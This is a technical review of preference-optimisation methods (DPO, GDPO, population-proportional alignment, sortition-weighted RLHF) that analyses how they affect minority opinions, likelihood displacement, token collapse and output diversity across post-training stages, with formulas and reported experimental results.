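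The preference loss is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. When the belief is "very bad job", the critical text is always preferred, and when it is "somewhat good job", the favourable text is. The pairs no longer conflict because they have different prompts. Amplifying these preferences makes the text fit the belief more reliably but doesn't necessarily change how often the model produces each belief.

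### The test on three countries

Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and the answers people gave in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They used GPT-3.5 to reword each question in several styles and write a short reply for every possible answer. In each training pair, the winning reply expressed an answer drawn in proportion to how often people in that country chose it, and the losing reply expressed one of the other answers, chosen at random.

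They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the country's answers. With $m$ as the average of two distributions $p$ and $q$, this distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}.$$

For an 80/20 target, a model that splits 70/30 has a distance of about 0.08 and a model that splits 99/1 has a distance of about 0.24. The results were:

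| Model and country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO came closest to the population in every case. SFT on proportional data came closer than DPO for both models and all three countries. DPO started from the SFT model, so it undid part of what SFT had learned, mostly early in training.

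The way Yao and colleagues built the pairs makes this result predictable. Answer $i$ beats answer $j$ in a fraction $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of their pairs, where $p_i$ is the share of people who gave answer $i$. This fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of $\log p_i$, so the optimal DPO model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. If SFT had already matched the population, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would be proportional to $p^{11}$. On the European Union question, where 56 per cent of respondents said "somewhat good job" and the next most common answer had 24 per cent, that model would give the top answer about 99.99 per cent of the time.

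Yao and colleagues also trained models with each half of GDPO alone. The calibration loss, which is the half that more closely resembles SFT, brought the models' beliefs much closer to the population's shares, but the preference loss did not.

The preference loss probably helps the text match the belief. According to an AI judge, the larger model's text expressed the belief it had just predicted in 58 per cent of cases for the United States with GDPO, compared with 47 per cent for both SFT and DPO. Even with GDPO, about four in ten replies didn't express the predicted belief. The distances in the table describe the predicted beliefs, so the opinions a user reads could have quite different proportions.

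Yao and colleagues also offer as evidence one reply from each method to the European Union question. GDPO's reply is "very bad job", an answer that 8 per cent of respondents gave. One reply cannot show how often GDPO gives each answer, because a model that always answered this way could have produced it.

A second test used real reviews of 692 films, with the star rating as the belief and the review as the text. GDPO again came closest to the actual distribution of ratings. Yao and colleagues merged the five star ratings into three classes to check whether reviews matched their ratings, because their AI judge identified the exact rating only 70 per cent of the time.

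### What later work adds

GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, so the exact distances are mainly of historical interest. Later uses of GDPO don't necessarily test its central claim. For example, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts GDPO to clusters of users as a baseline for personalisation, which is a different goal from matching a population's shares. In *A-IPO*, Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) object that GDPO depends heavily on sorting people into the right belief groups.

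The calibration step has better support than the method as a whole. In the survey experiments described earlier, training newer models on people's answers, with no preference loss, also brought the models' answers closer to the population's. Huang and colleagues call one version of this training "token fine-tuning" because it directly fits the probabilities of the answer tokens.

Calibration is much harder without a short list of answers. Jo tried it on open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, using the answers of 100 respondents as the target. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of them, the fine-tuned model produced no answer that any respondent had given. The training also reduced the model's creative ability. GDPO avoids the difficulty by giving each degree of agreement its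 own token, but this works only if someone has identified the beliefs in advance.

### What comparisons reveal about group sizes

Most preference datasets record only pairs of answers and the winner of each pair, not beliefs. With two possible answers, this can be enough to find the size of each group, because an 80/20 vote gives the group sizes if people vote consistently. Kim and colleagues show that with three possible answers, pairwise votes are no longer enough to determine those sizes.

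Imagine that people want a travel assistant to suggest a holiday. Their rankings, with percentages from an example by Kim and colleagues, are:

- 30 per cent prefer the beach, then the mountains, then a city.
- 45 per cent prefer the mountains, then the beach, then a city.
- 25 per cent prefer a city, then the beach, then the mountains.

The beach beats the mountains by 55 to 45, because people who want a city have the beach as their second choice. Both the beach and the mountains beat a city by 75 to 25.

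A different population could produce the same votes. Suppose 55 per cent rank the beach first, then the mountains, then a city. Another 20 per cent rank the mountains first, then the beach, then a city, and 25 per cent rank a city first, then the mountains, then the beach. All three comparisons have the same results as before, but the beach is now the first choice of 55 per cent instead of 30. More anonymous votes can't show which population is real.

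The votes do set limits, however. Everyone whose first choice is the mountains votes for the mountains in every comparison. The group can therefore be no larger than the mountains' worst result, which is 45 per cent. In general, if $w_i$ is the share of people whose first choice is option $i$, then

$$w_i\le u_i=\min_{j\ne i}P(i\succ j),$$

where $P(i\succ j)$ is the share of votes that $i$ receives against $j$. The limits are 55 per cent for the beach, 45 for the mountains and 25 for a city. Because the three groups must add up to 100 per cent, the beach group is also at least 30 per cent and the mountain group at least 20. The city group could be anywhere from 0 to 25.

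Kim and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to its upper limit:

$$\pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The limits add up to 1.25, so the assistant would suggest the beach 44 per cent of the time, the mountains 36 per cent and a city 20 per cent. The beach gets more than its 30 per cent because the votes are consistent with up to 55 per cent of people wanting it most. The other two destinations each get four fifths of their proportional share.

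Since no group can exceed its upper limit, the method guarantees every group at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, or 0.8 in this example. A developer can calculate this number from the votes without knowing the true group sizes.

### Four requirements

Kim and colleagues choose this rule because it meets four requirements, or axioms. Two are standard in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision:

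- Monotonicity: if someone moves an option up in their ranking, its probability must not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one option above another, it must get at least as much probability.

They add two of their own, population-proportional alignment and population-bounded manipulability. The first requires every option's probability to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The proportionality score is the lowest ratio of an option's probability to that share, $\min_i \pi(i)/w_i$. It is 1 when the match is exact and 0 when some group never gets its first choice. The second limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by lying about the rest of its ranking.

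RLHF without a divergence penalty fails both new requirements. It picks the option with the best average result across comparisons, which here is the beach, so 70 per cent of people never get their first choice. If the mountain group lied and ranked the beach last, the beach would lose its comparison with a city, its average would fall below that of the mountains, and the model would suggest the mountains every time instead.

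With Kim and colleagues' method, the same lie raises the mountains from 36 to 45 per cent, which equals the group's true share. They prove that a group with share $w$ can't push its favourite above $(1+w)/2$. This limit is loose for small groups, since one with a 10 per cent share could in principle push its favourite to 55 per cent.

A simpler rule, random dictatorship, satisfies all four requirements perfectly. It picks a person at random and follows their first choice, so each option's chance of being chosen equals the share of people who rank it first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can gain by lying under this rule. It also shows that, if people's preferences fit a linear model, a single AI model can have the same average effect on people's welfare as the rule. But the rule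 needs each person's preferences separately, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

For the same reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee a high proportionality score for every population. Suppose ten options all tie 50 to 50. One of them might be the first choice of half the people and the last choice of the other half, but the votes don't show which one. The safest policy gives each option 10 per cent, a fifth of the 50 per cent that half of the population should get.

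The votes also don't record how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three groups of equal size judging summaries, where one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and the third slightly prefers medium length. DPO ranks medium length first, although long and short summaries both give higher average satisfaction. The paper proves that no method can reliably rank answers by average satisfaction without information about who cast which vote.

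A developer who is still collecting data can avoid much of this by recording an anonymous ID for each rater. If the same person compares all three holidays, their three votes usually reveal their whole ranking.

### Proportionality or the option that beats every other

In the holiday example, the beach wins a majority against each alternative. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many voting rules are designed to choose it whenever one exists. No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also give every group some representation. With a 55/45 split between two options, always choosing the majority's option leaves 45 per cent of people without representation.

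Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by adding a sharpness setting $\kappa$:

$$\pi(i)\propto u_i\,e^{\kappa u_i}.$$

At $\kappa=0$ this is the original rule. At $\kappa=10$ the assistant suggests the beach about 76 per cent of the time, the mountains 23 per cent and a city 2 per cent. At $\kappa=100$ it suggests the beach more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

In a test on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of comparisons but had a proportionality score of 0. The proportional rule's recommendations beat a random film in only 60 per cent but scored 0.49, so even the worst-served group got about half of its proportional share. Raising $\kappa$ moved the results smoothly from one extreme to the other.

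The method worked less well when they used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model. To find $u_i$ for a text, the model has to learn which rival text would do best against it, and then adjust its own probabilities to match. Kim and colleagues tried one task with ten favourite colours and 1,000 simulated people, and two with 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups of 80 and 20 per cent. In one of these, the groups wanted simple or expert answers, and in the other, friendly or unfriendly ones. The win rate below is against the original model:

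| Task | Win rate, proportional rule | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality score, proportional rule | Proportionality score, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Simple or expert | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

The scores are better than DPO's but still low. A model that named all ten colours equally often would score at least 0.1 for any population, which is more than the trained model scored.

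With only two groups, the rule should in theory match the population exactly and score 1. The high win rates suggest that the smaller group was under-represented. If so, the scores imply that its preferred style appeared in about 3 per cent of answers on the expertise task and 10 per cent on the friendliness task, instead of 20 per cent.

Kim and colleagues point to noise from the AI model that classified the answers. But errors equally common in both directions would make the minority style look more frequent than it was, not less. Another possible cause is the penalty for moving away from the original model, which they added to stabilize training. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method can work at scale.

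### Making the raters representative

A developer could instead leave the preference loss unchanged and change whose preferences it uses. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow sortition, or selection by lottery, from citizens' assemblies. The lottery has quotas so that the selected group resembles the population.

Their raters came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from several countries scored chatbot replies and gave demographic details. Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. Their algorithm chooses the lottery that satisfies the quotas and makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

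They trained Llama models with DPO in two ways. The Hard Panel version draws one panel and uses only its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel version keeps everyone but weights each person by their chance of selection, much as survey researchers weight a skewed sample. If $L_i$ is person $i$'s average loss, $\rho_i$ their chance of selection and $S$ the panel, then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac{1}{145}\sum_i\rho_i L_i.$$

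The left side is the average Hard Panel loss over all possible panels, and the right side is the Soft Panel loss.

To evaluate the models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They generated 40 questions for each principle and asked GPT-5.2 to rank the models' answers. The 8-billion-parameter Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, and beat a model trained on 230 raters whom PRISM had marked as representative of the US in 57.6 per cent. The Soft Panel model beat the all-rater model in only 52.0 per cent.

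Representativeness does not easily explain the large gap between the two panel models, because their losses are the same on average. Repetition might explain it. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, enough for two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the Hard Panel's 5,737 pairs and 12 through the 230 US raters' pairs. The models rank in the same order as their number of passes.

Sana and colleagues partly checked for this by shortening the two runs on smaller datasets so that the models' parameters changed about as much as in the full run. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. But the Hard Panel run still went through its data about 12 times. Training a model for equally long on data from 145 raters chosen without quotas would show how much the quotas contribute.

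Some of Soft Panel's small advantage could come from limiting the influence of the most active raters. Soft Panel gives each rater a fixed total weight, however many comparisons they made, while the all-rater version counts every comparison equally. The panel is also only loosely connected to the US, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the PRISM study's US sample.

None of these tests measured whether minority opinions kept their shares, and the DPO loss gives little reason to expect that they did. Suppose 90 per cent of a skewed pool prefers answer A, but only 70 per cent of the population does. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, correcting the pool lowers the optimal share of A from nearly 100 per cent to 99.98 per cent. The correction matters much more when it changes which side has the majority. If 55 per cent of the pool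 prefers A but only 45 per cent of the population does, the optimal model switches from giving A 88 per cent of the time to giving B 88 per cent of the time. To preserve the minority's share as well, a developer could use the panel to estimate what share of the population holds each opinion, then train on those shares with SFT or GDPO's calibration loss.

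## When a preference loss overlooks a change common to both answers

In the three-peak experiment, the DPO loss stayed the same when both outer peaks shrank by the same factor, even if the middle peak took more than 90 per cent of the output. Similarly, training a language model can widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer while making both less likely, and the lost probability goes to outputs that nobody compared.

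In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as from "Yes" to "yes", but sometimes it moves to answers with the opposite meaning. Such falls are common. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell over the whole test set.

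### How the preferred answer loses probability

Each peak in the three-peak model had its own logit, but a language model's answers share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that a small DPO step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

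$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities changes in proportion to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred answer loses probability if the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen when the two answers are similar.

Razin and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answer fell sharply even when they trained on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. In OLMo 1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

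This can happen because of how the model's output layer computes logits. The layer has a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, for agreement and emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0.2, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

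The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and a smaller Gemma model's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

To find the harmful pairs, they score each pair by $H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$, where $H$ is the sum of an answer's hidden states. This is the expression from the gradient formula with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

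Displacement does not always occur. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that both answers became less likely in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but that the preferred answers became more likely in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different data. They attribute the increase to the model's larger size and to clearer differences between the paired answers in its training data, since many pairs came from models of unequal ability.

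### A shift that all the answers share

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), a different team from PopAlign's, followed this drift in *ECHO* until models stopped producing usable text. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how serious their consequences would be. Their ranking loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. When there are only two answers to rank, it is almost the same as SimPO.

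After 504 steps, the model gave the best answer the highest score in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists. But 96 per cent of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated the token "textt". At the positions Li and colleagues measured, 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost had gone to "textt".

They repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training length, twelve onto a single token and two into repeating forms of one word, such as "crash". Llama 3.2 3B stayed fluent. The other two were trained for only three times the original length and had not collapsed by then. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama 2 also collapsed, onto the ordinary token "Conf".

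Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden states. They subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. The resulting vector, the common-mode offset, was nearly the same for different prompts and for chosen and rejected answers. If $\delta$ is such a shared shift, an answer's score changes by

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\Big[w_{y_t}\cdot\delta-\log\sum_v p_t(v)\,e^{w_v\cdot\delta}\Big],$$

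where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $w_v$ is the output vector of token $v$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the base model gives to $v$ at position $t$. The first term is the shift in the logit of the answer's own token. The second is the cost of raising other tokens.

Suppose the offset raises one rare token's logit by 40 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the base model gave that token a probability of $e^{-25}$ at every position, the sum in the second term is about $e^{15}$. The log-probability of every token in both answers then falls by about 15 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the gap between the answers stays the same.

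In four collapsing runs, adding the trained offset to the base model lowered both answers' scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The offset therefore affects the ranking loss, but only weakly. For small shifts, the loss constrains only one direction, the difference between the two answers' average gradients, and the offsets were nearly perpendicular to it.

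### When one token takes over

The rare token overtakes the base model's top token once the offset's boost exceeds the base model's preference for that top token, a gap that was typically between 17 and 39 nats. In 510 snapshots taken during training, no single token ranked first at most positions while the median boost was smaller than the gap. Exceeding the gap doesn't guarantee a collapse, since the boost in Llama 3.2 3B reached 2.75 times the gap without one. Rare tokens with unusually long output vectors are the most likely to take over, because the same offset raises their logits more.

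Li and colleagues also tested whether the offset causes the collapse. When they added it to an untrained base model, the same token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of equal length did not have this effect. In the collapsed Llama 2 model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced degenerate answers from 100 to 0 per cent on 60 prompts.

This result conflicts with Jian and colleagues' theorem that the probability lost by the preferred answer goes mainly to the output that is already most likely. The tokens that became dominant here initially ranked far below the most likely one.

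### Why ranking accuracy stays high

A ranking test compares the scores of two existing answers. It doesn't sample from the model, so it can't show that the model would no longer write either one. The table shows runs in which Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on UltraFeedback pairs. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's text higher than the base model's.

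| Loss and training length | Ranking accuracy | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, three times | 64% | 1% | 66% |
| Per-token ranking, normal | 68% | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, normal | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times | 76% | 80% | 7% |

Across 17 such runs, the rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between losses that changed the model gently and losses that changed it a lot. Because these are runs of one model with different losses and settings, not the 17 lineages, the correlation doesn't mean that better ranking always harms a model.

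The normal SimPO run shows another kind of damage. Its texts became strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition doesn't detect.

Textbook DPO avoided collapse in these tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to how large the gap between the two answers must be before the loss's gradient nearly vanishes. For a loss that averages over tokens, they put that gap at about $5/\beta$ nats per token, or 42 at their β of 0.12. DPO sums the log-probabilities, so the gap is about $5/(\beta|y|)$ nats per token, or 0.3 at β = 0.1 for answers of 182 tokens. DPO's reference model doesn't explain the difference, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse.

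By the same formula, DPO on one-token answers would keep widening the gap until it reached 50 nats. DPO's protection may therefore not extend to survey options or the "Yes" and "No" tests, although Li and colleagues didn't test such short answers.

### Penalising the offset

To prevent the collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the offset from the hidden states when they compute the rejected answers' scores. Training can then no longer lower those scores by enlarging the offset. They also penalise the offset's length, its largest boost to any token, or both. With $W$ for the matrix of output vectors, $\bar b$ for the offset and $\kappa$ for a smoothing constant, the penalty on the boost is proportional to

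$$\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa},$$

a smooth version of the maximum. On the driving data, this prevented collapse in all four base models they tried, three of them at three times the normal training length. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 94 and 96 per cent.

Combined with an SFT term on the chosen answers, the remedy won 65 per cent of comparisons with the base model on UltraFeedback. But the ranking loss with the same SFT term and no control of the offset won 64 per cent, and textbook DPO did about as well. At six times the normal length, the two OLMo models moved probability to punctuation, early endings or families of related words. A further penalty solved this for one of them. Li and colleagues note that they tuned the penalties on the driving data, repeated only the main settings with other random seeds, and mostly started from base models rather than models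 that had already been through SFT.

### What the comparisons must cover

Preference data can't correct an output that never appears in them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a condition called global coverage. The comparison answers come from the reference model, and for every model $\pi$ that training could produce, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

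must stay below some fixed number $C$ for all answers. They prove that DPO needs this condition to guarantee a good result. Online reinforcement learning needs it only for models within a limited reverse KL divergence of the reference model.

Their counterexample has three answers, and the reference model never gives the third. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for the other two are both too low by $\varepsilon$. The probability of each is then $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ times what it should be, and the third answer receives the remaining $1-e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third answer 9.5 per cent, and an error of 0.05 gives it 39 per cent. Like the earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues, this one describes a model that fits the data, but gradient descent may not reach it.

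Moving probability to answers that don't appear in the data can also help. In another example by Song and colleagues, three equally likely answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model learns one weight per feature. Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which the second answer beats the third. When the third answer's probability has fallen to 9 per cent, the second's has fallen to 24 per cent and the first's has risen to 67 per cent. This is an improvement if the first answer is the best, but the data don't show whether it is.

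Coverage is a condition for achieving high reward and does not guarantee varied outputs. Song and colleagues prove that if learned rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, reinforcement learning keeps the reverse KL divergence below $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 20, but losing the middle peak of the three-peak model entirely would produce a divergence of only 0.28, so the bound does not rule out that loss.

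### When an absent mode survives

Small updates help because the shared shift takes time to grow. In two runs that trained all of Llama 2's parameters, collapse began when the sum of the learning rates over all steps reached about 0.00017. From this, Li and colleagues correctly predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300. Stopping early can also prevent milder damage. Li and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model released with SimPO, using the official settings, and the reward model scored the trained model's texts above the original's on 63 per cent of prompts. After three times as much training, the figure was 34 per cent.

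Adding a likelihood term raises the probability of preferred answers directly, so a fall in that probability now increases the loss. The term prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw, though filtering the pairs worked better. Jian and colleagues build it into a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem finds the lowest SFT loss on preferred answers, and the outer one minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty for exceeding that minimum. They also penalise the model when the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred answer's. When it isn't longer, the overlap between the two gradients can't exceed $\|g_w\|^2$, so a small DPO step can't lower the preferred answer's probability. On school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 44.3 per cent after SFT, 35.4 after DPO and 49.3 with the bilevel method.

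But a likelihood (SFT) term on the chosen answers doesn't protect a mode that is absent from them. In the three-peak example at β = 1, the pairwise loss is the same whatever share of probability the middle peak gets, so adding even a tiny SFT term makes zero the best share. The middle peak is kept only if the added examples include it, as in replay. The SFT term didn't reliably stop the *ECHO* collapse either. After three times the normal training, 71 per cent of the displaced probability still went to one token, mostly after the end of the desired answer, where the term had no effect.

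A penalty on the model's own outputs can constrain answers that the preference pairs leave out. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds such a penalty to DPO. During training, the model writes new answers, which need no labels, and HyPO uses them to estimate and limit the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. In the three-peak example, a small penalty of this kind selects, from the tied solutions, the one that gives each peak a third of the probability, so the middle peak survives. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44 to 51 per cent.

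This penalty is much better at stopping a once-improbable output from taking over than at preserving a rare mode. If the model now almost always writes a token to which the reference model gave a probability of $e^{-25}$, each occurrence adds about 25 to the estimate. Losing a mode with a 1 per cent share adds only 0.01. Song and colleagues didn't measure whether particular modes survived.

On-policy sampling brings outputs into the comparisons as they become common. If a model starts repeating "textt", the repetition appears in its samples and a judge can mark it down. A mode that is missing from a fixed dataset can also reappear this way, but the judge then has to prefer it to other answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling usually led to higher rewards, especially when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. They also argue that it concentrates probability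 on a subset of the good answers, so higher reward doesn't show that every mode survived. Sampling once before training isn't enough, because the models whose refusals collapsed had generated their own training pairs.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated sampling can itself reduce variety under IPO. It studies training in rounds, where the latest model writes the answers to be compared and may also replace the reference model. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the model starts with an even split. In the paper's formula, each round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.3/\beta}$ if each new model becomes the next reference. At β = 1, A's share is 57 per cent after one round, 95 per cent after ten and 99.8 per cent after twenty. If the original reference model is kept, the share stays at 57 per cent after the first round.

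## Measuring each stage of a full post-training pipeline

Most of the experiments so far test one training method at a time. Developers of chat models usually apply SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A mode can survive one stage and disappear in the next, and testing only the finished model doesn't show which stage removed it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) therefore measured variety after every stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage.

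### Three routes from one base model

The 13 checkpoints have about 7 billion parameters each and go back to the same base model, which had learned to predict text but had received no fine-tuning. From there the developers took three routes, or lineages:

- Think: SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two teacher models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1), followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
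- Instruct: SFT on about 2.2 million answers without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two stages.
- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

The Instruct lineage's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, not from the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning before comparing answers, so the results cover only the final answers a user would read.

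### The Vendi score

Their main measure is semantic diversity, the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. A separate model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing answers with similar meanings close together. The measure is 0 when all answers are identical and 1 when they are unrelated.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For $K$ answers, one writes the similarity of every pair into a $K\times K$ table, divides the table by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1. The score is

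$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Identical answers score 1 and $K$ unrelated answers score $K$. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. If answers are identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares. A 70/30 split then scores 1.84, close to the 1.7 effective options that the collision probability gives.

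Real answers are never that clear-cut, so the score isn't a count of modes. For example, sixteen paraphrases of one idea score 1.93 if each is at a distance of 0.12 from all the others. Sixteen answers are also too few to detect a rare mode reliably.

### Which stage removes the variety

Averaged over the tasks, semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity:

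| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, SFT caused the largest drop in both Think and Instruct, although Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct at DPO. DPO caused the largest drop in Instruct on six of the 15 tasks, including two of the three summarisation tasks.

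In the Instruct row, SFT started from a model that had already lost 62 points and ended at −38, so this second round of SFT restored 24 points. Diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model had 34 per cent of the base model's diversity after the Think data and 93 per cent after the Instruct data. DPO then cut it to 45 per cent. The same loss function reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another, which is hard to explain if SFT inherently destroys diversity.

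DPO removed over a third of the diversity that remained in Instruct, which had more left to lose, but only about a tenth of what remained in Think. One would expect this from a method that can turn a modest majority into near-certainty, though the two lineages also used different preference pairs.

Some of the variety behind RL-Zero's 93 per cent probably survived because training changed these models so little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think.

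Measuring only the variety of wording would have missed the collapse. On story prompts in the Think lineage, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the finished model's stories were more similar in meaning despite their more varied wording.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, and nobody would want that variety back. To separate this from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only:

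| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

On GSM8K, for example, diversity in the Think lineage fell by 0.121 across all answers and by 0.085 across correct ones. By this calculation, about 70 per cent of the fall comes from correct answers becoming less varied, and the rest comes from the removal of errors.

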